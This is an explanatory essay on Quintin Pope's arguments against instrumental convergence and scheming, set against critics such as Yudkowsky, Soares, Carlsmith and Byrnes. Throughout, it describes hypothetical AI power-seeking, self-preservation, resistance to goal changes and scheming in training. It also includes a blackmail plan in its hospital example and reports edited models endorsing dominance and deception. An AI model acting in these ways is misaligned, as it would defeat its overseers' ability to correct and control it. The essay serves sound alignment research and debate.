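# Quintin Pope on instrumental convergence and whether goal-directedness is the default

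## The power-seeking argument and the people who dispute it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. It is central to the case that advanced AI could endanger humanity, because it gives a reason to expect an AI system to seek power even if nobody designed it to. Quintin Pope, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend), disputes an early step in this case. He thinks that training a neural network does not by default produce a coherent agent with one overriding goal, and that without such an agent the rest of the case has little to apply to.

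Most versions of the case reduce to four steps:

1. Training a capable AI yields a system with goals.
2. The system pursues those goals coherently across contexts, including contexts unlike the ones it met in training.
3. Most goals make power useful. Power here means the ability to bring about many different outcomes, so money, computers, influence and simply staying switched on all add to it.
4. So the system seeks power, against human beings if need be.

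Writers break the power-seeking argument into different steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, restated in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), has six premises about the years up to 2070: powerful agentic AI becomes feasible, people have strong incentives to build it, aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, some misaligned ones seek power over humans, this scales up until humanity has lost all control, and that loss is an existential catastrophe. The four-step version leaves out the incentives and the question of whether the AI would win, because Pope mostly disputes other parts of the argument.

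### What an agent with goals has reason to do

Step 3, the usefulness of power, has the longest history. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in a conference volume in February 2008) lists "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", that Omohundro expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design. He expected a goal-seeking system to try to improve itself, protect itself from harm and acquire resources. He also expected it to come to represent its goals as a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the system wants it, and to guard that function against tampering.

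Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. Some means would raise an agent's chance of success across many final goals and many situations, and Bostrom infers that these are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". If an agent's goal concerns the future, and the agent could help achieve it by continuing to exist, then it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. Similar reasoning gives it a reason not to let anyone change its goal. Bostrom also points out that even a goal as small as making 32 paperclips need not limit the resources an agent could use. After making them, the agent could use more resources to check the count, and then to check the check, as long as this doesn't set back anything else it cares about.

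In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used instrumental convergence to suggest that the "default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". Gallow quotes this line in *Instrumental Divergence* and says that Bostrom hedges it and never sets out the full argument.

All of this concerns what an agent with goals has reason to do, and it leaves open whether training produces such an agent. Defenders of the thesis accept this. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where much of the dispute has taken place, presents the thesis as a claim about the space of possible agents and warns against reading it as a forecast of what will happen in any particular laboratory. Its example is air travel. Nearly everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they wanted to get somewhere, not because people have a special urge to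 buy tickets. If they had no destination, there would be no reason to predict that they would buy a ticket.

To test the thesis, Gallow grants that a superintelligent system has desires and that, absent careful design, we should treat those desires as a random draw from all possible ones. He considers doubts about both assumptions fair, since plenty of technology performs tasks without wanting anything, and a system trained for a task seems likelier to want that task than some arbitrary thing. Under these assumptions, he uses decision theory to find three biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that leave more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. For example, a system that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources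 on the way to the shop.

There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4, because something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. For the argument to end in catastrophe, he says, AI systems would have to want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

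This is persuasive about people. But Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has several competing values, and step 2, as usually read, describes an agent with one goal that it pursues everywhere. Such an agent's only reasons against a useful crime are the resources it would take and the chance of failure, whereas an agent with many values might never consider the crime. So the inference from "power is useful" to "the system will seek power" is fairly strong if training produces the first kind of agent and quite weak if it produces the second.

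### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Nobody sets them by hand. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on some examples, and a training program then lowers it by gradient descent. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, the program moves every weight a little that way, and it repeats this a huge number of times. In symbols:

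θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. The common form is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. A large language model gets most of its training this way, by predicting the next piece of text in a vast body of human writing. The loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the text that came next.

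Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from behaviour. The network tries something, a numerical reward scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One of the simplest algorithms, REINFORCE, changes the weights by

Δθ = η(R − b)∇log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the action a that it took, R is the reward it received, and b is a baseline, roughly the reward one would have expected. If the action did better than expected, its probability goes up; if worse, down. For language models the reward often comes from human ratings of answers, or from an automatic check such as whether a program runs correctly.

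Neither formula contains a term that specifies what the system should want. The reward only multiplies the change to the weights. The network may end up valuing reward, valuing something that went along with reward in training, or having nothing that deserves to be called a goal. The update rule alone does not determine which, so step 1 needs its own argument.

### Two senses of "goal-directed"

People also mean different things when they say that a system has goals. In the strong sense, a goal-directed system capably pursues one fixed goal in every context, like someone so desperate to get out of debt that they judge every meal, friendship and job offer by its effect on what they owe. In the weak sense, a system can pursue goals capably, but the context determines which goal it pursues, if any. For example, a taxi driver plans a route to whatever address the passenger gives, finds a way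 round a closed bridge, and then forgets the address. We wouldn't expect the driver to try to take control of the roads to make sure of arriving.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, draws a similar distinction and argues that the case for catastrophe shifts from one side of it to the other. A utility maximiser, at one extreme, always does whatever scores best on a single utility function, given its beliefs. For many such functions, it would have reason to control anything that gives it leverage. No physical system can maximise utility exactly, because the computation is intractable, so real systems fall short of this extreme. Grace illustrates the range with thermostats. An ordinary one switches the heating on and off, a cleverer one also opens and closes the windows, and one much closer to a utility maximiser would keep your room at 68 degrees by buying research,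 influencing your culture and building a mining empire.

Grace thinks there is a lot of room for AI systems that are only weakly goal-directed. A machine made of very many if-then reflexes might tidy a house reliably and never look for a strange new way to do it. Grace also imagines an AI that works to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts, plans and thinks about comparative advantage, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its makers didn't design it to behave that way. A good planner like this can still find extra resources or access useful for its job, so weak goal-directedness does not rule out power-seeking. It does remove the reason to expect the same aim behind every action, in every context, for years.

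Commercial pressure is a standard reason to expect goal-directed AI, but Grace doubts that it will produce goal-directedness in the strong sense. Buyers want a system that can take an objective and carry it out, but they don't want the side effects of a maximiser whose objective is slightly off. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. This seems right, but buyers' preferences only help if the side effects appear while people can still switch to another product.

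Researchers don't even agree on whether anyone can find out which sense of goal-directedness applies to a given system. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine attempts to infer goals from behaviour and to find them in a model's internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The workshop paper *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) is more optimistic and proposes tests that intervene on a system to see whether it really stores and stabilises information about a goal or only appears to.

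### Pope, Turner and their critics

When Pope began doctoral work in computer science at Oregon State University in 2019, he thought the default path for AI would "end up quite poorly for us", according to the university's February 2024 profile, *The conscience of AI*. He and his supervisor, Xiaoli Fern, studied how tiny changes to a film review could make a language model classify it as negative instead of positive. That work led to a conference paper in 2021 and made him less worried about AI.

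He and Alex Turner then developed shard theory, the view that reward builds up many context-dependent influences on decisions rather than one overall goal. Turner is the lead author of theorems under which most reward functions make power-seeking optimal, but he has since come to doubt how much they show about trained networks. Pope also worked on shard theory with junior researchers at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment. On his LessWrong page, he describes one of those projects as preparation for AIs that shape their own development or that of their successors, so he has worked on what could go wrong despite his optimism.

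Pope's best-known essay is probably *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which won one of the $50,000 first prizes in the AI Worldviews Contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new domains while its good behaviour fails to keep up. People who fear it often cite human evolution as a precedent. Pope answers that human abilities took off for specific mechanical reasons, and that the precedent is worthless unless those reasons also hold for AI research. Later in 2023, he and Nora Belrose, a frequent co-author, launched the website AI Optimists with the essay *AI is easy to control*.

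Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take the other side. MIRI is a nonprofit whose leading figures expect superhuman AI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. Both sides agree that nobody designs these systems' minds directly. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* describes modern AIs as "grown" by automated processes, and treats this as a reason to doubt that developers can control them. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope (2023) takes the same process as grounds for hope. He argues that evolution could shape human values only indirectly, through genes that set up a learning process, whereas gradient descent acts directly on the weights that hold whatever values an AI has.

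### What Pope's probabilities are about

Pope has published several estimates of different risks from AI. In March 2023, in the essay on Yudkowsky, he put his "current estimate of doom" at around 5%. Doom there is roughly the outcome that Yudkowsky thought nearly certain, that AI ends humanity. In late 2023 he and Belrose gave about 1% for human extinction from AI. Byrnes (2023) quotes that figure in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, along with their description of it as "a tail risk worth considering". In February 2024, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". A scheming AI behaves well in training to gain power later for a hidden goal. The Oregon State profile, from the same month, gives Pope's estimate of "pure AI doom" as below 1%.

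The 5% and 0.1% figures measure different things. The 0.1% is for scheming that arises by itself, which is only one route to disaster, so someone can think it very unlikely and still put the chance of extinction higher. The drop from 5% to 1% could reflect a change of mind, the effect of writing with a co-author, or the imprecision of such estimates.

The word "spontaneous" is important here. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who is much more pessimistic than Pope, argues that the danger would remain even if control had an easy technical solution, because somebody would eventually build an AI that badly wants something. People have tried to since the field began, and some will do it for money, for prestige or to see what happens. Byrnes adds that *AI is easy to control* relies on properties of current language models, and that its evidence would not apply to an AI trained in a very different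 way. He is right that a low estimate of what training does by accident is weak evidence about what people might do on purpose. Pope's worries about people are different. He told his university that AI resources could become over-centralised, and that AI could make censorship more effective or freeze social progress.

His main essays dispute steps 1 and 2. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Pope challenges the usual picture behind step 1, saying that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. Belrose and Pope add that RL is a kind of imitation in which the network also learns to avoid attempts that earned less than expected, and that an AI learns a collection of habits that different contexts switch on. If so, training does not automatically produce the coherence in step 2. Pope disputes step 3 much less. He writes that he would not want alignment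 techniques that let someone easily turn a language model into an agent obsessed with making paperclips, which suggests he does not think such an agent would be harmless.

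## Pope's case that training produces context-dependent habits, not one overriding goal

On the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky said that a network trained very hard to predict humans might come to like tiny pseudo-humans that never appeared in its training data and are much easier to predict than real ones. He called this a wild guess. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope replies by distinguishing what a system does from what it wants. GPT models, the language models behind ChatGPT, predict human text, but he doesn't think they want to predict it well.

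Pope points out that water runs downhill and so ends up with little gravitational potential energy, but it never digs out a lakebed to get lower still, as something that wanted low energy might. He applies a similar test to language models. He reports that when a model is told in a prompt that it can influence which texts go into its future training data, it chooses texts that suit the character in the prompt, rather than simply those that are easiest to predict.

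Pope also argued from human behavior. The brain learns to predict what the eyes will see next, yet nobody sits in a dark room to make those predictions more accurate. After two readers objected, Pope added that he had overclaimed. The brain computes some of its rewards from its own activity, and one of those might track how predictable a scene is. If confusing scenes often come shortly before something unpleasant, a person may also start to dislike confusing scenes for their own sake. He still thinks few people care much about predictability. But the concession matters because it describes a way for a learner to end up valuing something close to its own training objective.

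The water comparison shows that optimisation can happen without wanting, but not that a large network wants nothing, since a network, unlike water, can represent its options. The test with prompts is better evidence, though it covers only what models of early 2023 wrote when asked. Neither quite rules out what Yudkowsky expected, which was that the network would want some odd thing that had become attached to prediction, rather than accurate predictions themselves. Such a goal would be enough for step 1 of the power-seeking argument, which requires only that the system has some goal.

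### How reward builds up values

Pope argues that a reward makes a network think more like it did before the reward. This fits the REINFORCE rule, which does not directly reinforce actions the network never tried. So the effect of a reward depends on when it arrives, what the network was thinking at the time, and which other patterns of thought resemble that thinking.

Shard theory applies this to human values. Suppose a small child finds biscuits in a kitchen cupboard. The taste strengthens whatever behaviour led to them, at first perhaps just reaching into an open cupboard, and later fetching a chair or asking a parent nicely. The result is a learned influence on the child's decisions, called a shard, and other shards form around a parent's approval or a friend's company. The biscuit shard can support quite clever planning in the kitchen but have almost no effect during a game of football.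 Pope and Turner think that a person's values consist of many such influences, and they expect something similar in networks that learn from reward.

Pope uses this account against a thought experiment. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed to build machines that get positive reinforcement when human faces, voices and bodies show happiness. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's scheme would work, but he rejects the objection because it assumes that an agent tries to maximise the output of its reward function. On his account, if a machine earned its rewards by cheering people up, those rewards would strengthen its habits of doing so.

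This argument is persuasive about simple habits. But an agent might also earn reward by working out what the scorer rewards and then producing it. That pattern of thought also comes before the reward, so training would strengthen it, and unlike most habits, it carries over to new tasks and scorers.

Pope uses Yudkowsky's strawberry challenge to argue that an AI's values depend on its training data. The challenge is to get an AI to make a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to the cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope answers that nobody could raise a human being who valued only copying a strawberry. With deep learning, he says, developers' success at instilling a tendency roughly follows how much data they have demonstrating it. They have about zero examples of people duplicating strawberries and a great many of people acting on ordinary human values. He would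 therefore give an AI many values by training it on broad objectives, such as following instructions, doing science and not disrupting things, and then direct it to copy the strawberry under human supervision.

If he is right, the single-minded agent in step 2 is unusually hard to make. However, human writing is also full of ambition, lying and coups, and a network that learns its values from human data will learn something from those. On the shard picture, such tendencies would appear only in some contexts. That is less alarming than one hidden aim driving all of the network's behavior, but it could still be dangerous.

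In a later forum exchange, Pope argued that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so a network would acquire them before it became capable enough to destroy civilisation. A reader replied that his examples concerned moral judgement, and that a model can judge actions correctly without caring about them.

### Why Pope rejects the comparison with evolution

Pessimists often point to human evolution as a case of training gone wrong. Yudkowsky's example is ice cream. Our ancestors evolved to want things like honey and cooked gazelle, and then ice cream came along and suited their taste buds better than anything in the ancestral environment. Pope thinks this comparison matches up the wrong parts. He divides every learning process into three levels:

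| Level | What it does | In humans | In AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores what the learner has picked up | Connectome, the pattern of connections between neurons | Weights |
| Bottom | Applies this to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activations, the numbers that the network computes as it runs |

Evolution selects at the top level, whereas gradient descent works on the middle level. Children don't inherit their parents' knowledge or values through their genes, so they have to learn from scratch.

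The ancient hunter and the modern ice-cream eater are separate training runs, with the same learning process but different data. No one person was trained on gazelle and then released into a world with ice cream. Modern people like ice cream because they eat it, their reward circuits fire, and they become more inclined to eat it again. Pope concludes that developers should not reward AIs for bad actions. He grants that this may not be easy, since RL often uses learned reward functions, and nobody knows exactly what those functions reward.

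He explains the sudden rise of human abilities in a similar way. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he assumes that a brain makes two updates per second over a 20-year generation, or about 1.2 billion steps of learning for each step of evolution. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when people died. If people then passed on even one part in 10,000 of it, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers don't discard learning on anything like that scale, so he sees no comparable source of sudden progress for a new system. He still thinks progress could speed up sharply once AIs do AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects those changes to be less abrupt and easier to test in advance.

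This is a strong reply to the precedent, but it shows only that human evolution is poor evidence that trained networks generalise badly, not that they generalise well. The gap between the levels may also matter less than Pope supposes. Even if evolution had selected behaviour directly, an animal could still have learned to pursue sugar instead of descendants, because sugar was a good enough guide to reproductive success at the time. The table's distinctions are also slightly less clear for models that reason at length before answering, since more of the work happens at the bottom level, though developers still train the weights that produce the reasoning.

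Pope prefers to compare AI training with how people learn within a lifetime, and he and Belrose think this comparison favours AI. In *AI is easy to control*, which Byrnes quotes at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they say that parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, through role models, rewards and punishments, and that most people still turn out reasonably pro-social. Developers, by contrast, can compute how to change each weight to get the behaviour they want. Byrnes attributes adults' kindness mostly to innate drives, which nobody yet knows how to write down. He also says it might take decades to explain why a language model wrote "apple" and not "banana". The apple example barely weakens their argument, because gradient descent can adjust a network that nobody understands. The innate drives are a bigger problem for Pope and Belrose.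 If children become kind mainly because evolution prepared them to, their upbringing is weak evidence of how easily training could make a network kind.

### Does a network have a slot for its goal?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope favour "goal reductionism", the view that talk of goals is a way to summarise patterns of behaviour. They contrast it with "goal realism", the view that a goal is an inner cause of behaviour. On the reductionist view, an AI's habits come first, and people may find it useful to describe some of them as the pursuit of a goal. A self-aware AI might describe itself that way too.

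Goal realism is most natural if a network contains a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot, so that the goal can change while the engine stays the same. Belrose and Pope doubt that gradient descent would build this, because it is inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who explains that an engine ready for any goal has to keep information that its current goal doesn't need, and can't take shortcuts that work for only one task. A taxi driver likewise has to know the whole city, while a bus driver with a single route can ignore the rest of it and learn every pothole and traffic light on the way. Belrose and Pope add that a network trained as a whole for one task generally does better than an assembly of separately trained modules.

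The efficiency argument is less convincing for general assistants. Developers train them on an enormous variety of requests, so general skills are more useful to them than a few fixed routines. Something like a goal slot could form, which each user's request fills temporarily. This would be goal-directedness in the weak sense, and it would not by itself give the assistant a lasting goal that carries across requests.

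Belrose and Pope also argue in *AI is easy to control* that if an AI were secretly planning to kill you, gradient descent would dismantle the circuitry for the plan and turn it into something that improves performance. Byrnes replies that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain won't necessarily overwrite the desire. He suspects that brains edit desires by a cruder method than gradient descent, so his example applies best to AIs that learn as brains do. For ordinary networks, the update rule partly supports Belrose and Pope, because it tends to repurpose circuitry that the network could use better. But it puts little or no pressure on circuitry that doesn't increase the loss on the training examples, and a secret plan that includes behaving well in training might not increase it.

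Pope has a more technical reason to distrust talk of inner objectives. In a footnote to *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he says that one can probably rewrite any network as a search for the minimum of some function without changing its behaviour. A simple version is easy to construct. If f(x) is the network's output for an input x, define

E(x, y) = ‖y − f(x)‖²

The network's output is now the y that minimises E, so the network has an "objective" but behaves exactly as before. A goal realist can fairly answer that E is as complicated as the network, whereas a real goal should be much simpler than the behaviour it explains. Still, the example shows that finding an objective inside a system isn't enough to tell us what the system will pursue.

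### The hospital planner

In Belrose and Pope's main example, a hospital plans its operations using a system with an explicit inner objective. A language model writes N possible plans, a classifier estimates the odds that each would lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest odds. Does the system want to avoid lawsuits, and would it go to dangerous lengths to avoid them if N were huge?

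The effect of N has an exact form. Let p(x) be the probability density with which the language model writes plan x, s(x) the classifier's score for that plan, and F(s) the share of the model's plans that score s or lower. If no two plans tie, the density of the plan that the system picks is

P(x) = N · p(x) · (1 − F(s(x)))^(N−1)

With N = 1 this is p(x), so the system does whatever the language model would have suggested. As N grows, the last factor removes nearly all plans except those with the lowest scores. Belrose and Pope say that the inner objective acts more like a Bayesian update than like the system's true goal, and the formula shows why, since the classifier only reweights plans that the language model could already write.

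The result then depends on which plans get the lowest scores. The classifier learned from old plans, some of which led to lawsuits, to tell safe plans from risky ones by simple features. Mentions of checking and cleaning probably lower the score. So the lowest scores go to plans that repeat such features to an absurd degree, such as one that has staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never perform the surgery. Inputs that fool a classifier like this are called adversarial examples. A plan to blackmail the administration into cancelling all future surgery might prevent lawsuits, but it wouldn't get the lowest score, because replacing the mentions of blackmail with mentions of cleaning would lower the score further. A larger N therefore produces sillier plans, but not a plot to seize power.

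Belrose and Pope admit in a footnote that a real optimiser inside a network is very unlikely to use a single step of random search. But they think the core dynamics would be similar, because any such optimiser uses an inner classifier's scores to select among computations.

This argument seems too quick. The hospital system is harmless largely because its classifier responds to features of the written plan and doesn't predict what would happen if staff carried it out. The system also doesn't refine promising plans. If the language model would write a particular plan once in a trillion attempts, the system needs about a trillion samples to find it. A capable planner would improve its plans step by step and score them by their predicted consequences. With good enough predictions, the blackmail plan could score well because it would work. And if the system learned from results, the endless cleaning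 wouldn't last, since the hospital would soon notice that nobody was operating on patients.

The point still partly holds, because a system that predicts consequences also makes errors, and a hard search will find them. A powerful planner might therefore pursue plans that only appear to succeed. But better predictions leave fewer errors to exploit, and developers have strong reasons to improve them.

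### Whether a tangle of habits stays a tangle

Nate Soares of MIRI partly agrees. He says he never assumed that a practical AI would have a separate goal that the rest of its mind pursues. He expects the first AI minds to be a mess of kludges instead, which is part of what worries him. Such a mind's eventual behaviour would depend on how it reflected on its internal tensions and resolved them, which its makers couldn't predict. He thinks a full superintelligence would act as if it had one particular goal, and by then it wouldn't let anyone change that goal.

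Even if training first produces context-dependent habits, that doesn't settle the argument in Pope's favour, because the habits may not last. One defender of Soares's view imagines an AI in which one part makes heavy water on Mondays and Tuesdays and another makes ordinary water on the other days. Each part could make more of its preferred water by disabling the other, or the two could agree on a compromise and merge. Either way, the original arrangement would tend to break down.

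This is plausible for parts that are already small maximisers and care about what happens when they aren't active. Most habits aren't like that. Someone who is quiet in libraries and loud at football matches feels no pressure to settle on one volume. People sympathetic to shard theory add that an agent with many values would judge any change to itself by those values, so it would have reason not to become a maximiser of just one of them. That is a good reason to think it wouldn't choose to become one, but it could still do so by mistake, particularly if it helped to train its successors.

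### What the habits do in new situations

The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what a frog is aiming at when it snaps at a fly. If the small black dots around it are usually flies, a frog that aims at black dots catches the same meals as one that aims at flies, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to assume that the frog has a goal with such precise content. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

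That works for frogs in ponds, but if someone dangles a black bead in front of the frog, it matters which description is right. Belrose and Pope say that an agent's goal can't change without changing its behaviour in some possible situation. A pessimist can therefore restate the worry without mentioning goals, by asking what the system will do in a situation unlike its training, such as a real chance to escape its developers' control. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that this is open, and they don't claim to know which patterns of behaviour become more influential in unfamiliar situations, or how those patterns shape what a language model does over a long time as an agent.

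A reader commenting on the essay brought up an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an RL agent trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Encouragingly, moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, though this fix depends on somebody knowing what to vary.

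Pope has posted no new essay on LessWrong since February 2024, but he has since studied the side effects of changes to language models. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compare a model's answers to the same prompts before and after a change. One language model reads some of the answers and proposes a difference between the versions. Another uses that description to score new answers without being told which version wrote them. The researchers keep the description only if it separates the versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of tests.

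In one case, editing ten facts in a small Llama model caused almost no change on a standard yes-or-no test of personality and values. In longer answers, however, the edited model often digressed to Albania, Belarus and the USSR, which made some sense because one edit concerned Albania's capital. It also more often endorsed maximising utility and dominance, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. In another case, training a Llama model on reasoning produced by another model, DeepSeek-R1, had the opposite effect. The original version sometimes played characters that considered autonomy, secrecy or gaining power, while the retrained one described itself as an AI without personal goals and favoured human supervision.

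These differences are in small models' writing rather than their actions, and the statistical tests cover the individual descriptions but not the broader themes. The differences after the factual edits were also modest. On the personality prompts, the descriptions that passed the tests correctly identified which of two answers came from which version about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results fit Pope's view that a model's behaviour is a collection of tendencies that training can shift in either direction. They also show that those shifts are hard to predict, since ten factual edits give no obvious reason to expect more talk of dominance.

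## Counting possible goals, and Turner's doubts about his power-seeking theorems

If training gives a network a collection of tendencies, we still have to predict which ones to know whether it will be dangerous. One way is to count possible goals. If most of the goals a trained system could have share some property, you conclude that training will probably produce a system with that property. Joe Carlsmith has argued this way for taking scheming seriously, and Alex Turner's theorems about power-seeking also rely on a count. In both cases, the dispute is over whether the number of possible goals of some kind is evidence of how likely training is to produce one.

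### Carlsmith's two arguments for scheming

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith asks what might motivate a model that gets high reward in training. It might want the reward itself or want to do the task as its developers intended, both of which are fairly specific goals. But it might also want something beyond the episode, the stretch of activity scored in training. A model that wants the world full of statues a century from now has a reason to score well today, because its developers might otherwise retrain it before it could build any. The same reasoning works for stamps, or for almost any other ambitious long-term goal.

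According to the strict counting argument, more goals lead to scheming than lead to high reward without it, so, other things equal, gradient descent will select a schemer. Carlsmith puts more weight on a hazy version, in which there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming and still get high reward, so scheming deserves a substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid them. This version doesn't require every goal to be equally likely. Carlsmith admits that it is "not especially principled", but he thinks much of the case for expecting schemers depends on some form of counting. For instance, people also commonly worry that gradient descent will at some point happen to find an ambitious long-term goal, and this is worrying partly because so many different goals would lead to scheming.

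### A count that gives the wrong answer

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. To do well on new problems, a network has to learn a fairly specific rule, but a network that only memorises its training examples can do anything on other inputs. So there are more memorisers than rule-learners, and all else equal, we should expect gradient descent to produce a memoriser.

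They work this out for a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998, so the number of ways to match problems with answers is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

The training set had only 992 problems. Fixing those answers leaves

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

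mappings that fit the training data perfectly. One of these picked at random would get each new problem right with probability 1 in 19,999, so it would solve about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of the mappings get more than half of the new problems right, but the number was too small for their software to represent. The real network did generalise to new problems.

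Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad mappings, at least when they sort inputs into two classes. Goldstein's team explicitly rewarded failure on held-out examples and produced networks that were nearly perfect on the training set but no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds, so ordinary training did not end up at bad solutions even though they were nearby.

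Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give every possibility the same probability if you have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. They mention a classic example, Bertrand's paradox, in which you draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle and pick a chord of the circle at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you join two random points on the circle, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The problem is at least as bad for goals, since wanting paperclips could count as one goal or as a million goals that differ in the size of the paperclip.

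Belrose and Pope consider a restricted principle, from the philosopher Michael Huemer, that applies only to whatever explains everything else. It might justify counting possible goals if goals were the inner cause of behaviour, but they reject that view of goals.

Carlsmith answered that people reason roughly this way all the time, and often sensibly. Suppose you know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. You would think it quite likely that he ate at a Chinese one. If you then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, that tells you something about his taste in leisure, but it isn't obvious that you should change your mind about the restaurant. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it was reasonable to worry about memorisation before anybody had trained the networks.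 The discovery that they generalise is evidence about what gradient descent favours, but someone still has to show that gradient descent disfavours schemers.

This is a good reply, because a schemer isn't much like a memoriser. A network that has memorised 992 sums will probably get the next one wrong, whereas a schemer would get it right because it can add and wants to look good. The parody refutes the strict argument, since the same inference leads to a false conclusion. It does less damage to the hazy argument. We know that gradient descent strongly favours rules that carry over to new cases, but scheming could be such a rule.

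### Counting programs instead of behaviours

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who takes scheming seriously, agreed that the count over mappings fails, but said that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings or programs, because many different programs can produce the same behaviour. He gave the example of learning a straight line from points that lie on it. There are a huge number of ways to memorise the points, but there are also a huge number of ways to implement the line, since you can take a short program for it and add code that doesn't affect its output.

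To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose every program is 2,000 bits long, the rule for the line takes 100 bits, and a table of the training points takes 1,000. The rule leaves 1,900 bits free, so 2^1,900 programs implement it. The table leaves 1,000 bits free to do anything on other inputs, so there are only 2^1,000 memorisers. Programs that implement the line therefore outnumber memorisers by a factor of 2^900. This kind of count correctly predicts that learners generalise, so the parody doesn't undermine it.

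Hubinger's correction rescues counting as a method, but it doesn't give the pessimists a count showing that scheming is likely. He said that he had no airtight argument that deception is likely in neural networks, and that nobody understands their parameter settings well enough to do the count properly. Belrose objected that counting programs describes an idealised learner that nobody could build, and saw little reason to expect gradient descent to resemble it.

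Steven Byrnes argues in a comment on the essay that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. In his example, the list of goals that begins with aardvarks and abacuses is much longer than the list that contains only helpfulness. Equivalently, a program that sets the goal to whatever random bits come next in memory is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness". Byrnes adds that if a system is capable enough to scheme, every goal is compatible with success in training, because the best way to serve any goal is to give the right answers until training ends.

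He concedes that most possible networks can't deceive anyone effectively, so counting is evidence against scheming unless we assume an AI powerful enough to do so. He also concedes that deception takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story, though he thinks this evidence against scheming might be tiny.

Byrnes's argument works if a network becomes able to scheme before training has settled its goals. Pope expects the opposite order, because he thinks human values are easy to learn and so will be learned early. If a model already has the goal of following instructions when it first understands that it is in training, the existence of many other goals that would also do well in training doesn't make it adopt any of them. The disagreement is therefore about the order in which networks learn things, which can't be settled by counting possible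 goals.

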